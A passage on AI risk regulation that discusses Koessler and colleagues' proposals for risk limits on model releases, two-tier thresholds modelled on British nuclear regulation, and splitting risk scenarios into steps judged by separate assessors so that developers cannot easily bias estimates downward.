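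The penalty for crossing a limit can also reflect the uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit might require a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run further evaluations, without automatically stopping a release. They also describe using two limits. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10^-4 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10^-6. Between two such limits, operators typically have to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A hundredfold gap leaves room for error, and a regulator could place more of the burden of uncertainty on developers by comparing the upper end of their risk estimates with the limit. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better evidence, because it would reduce the margin they need.

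None of this removes the incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues propose splitting a scenario into steps and asking separate assessors about each one. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps the attacker release it. No single assessor could then easily bias the final estimate. But if each of five assessors halved their estimate, the product of the estimates would be 32 times too low, so the regulator would still need to check the steps itself.
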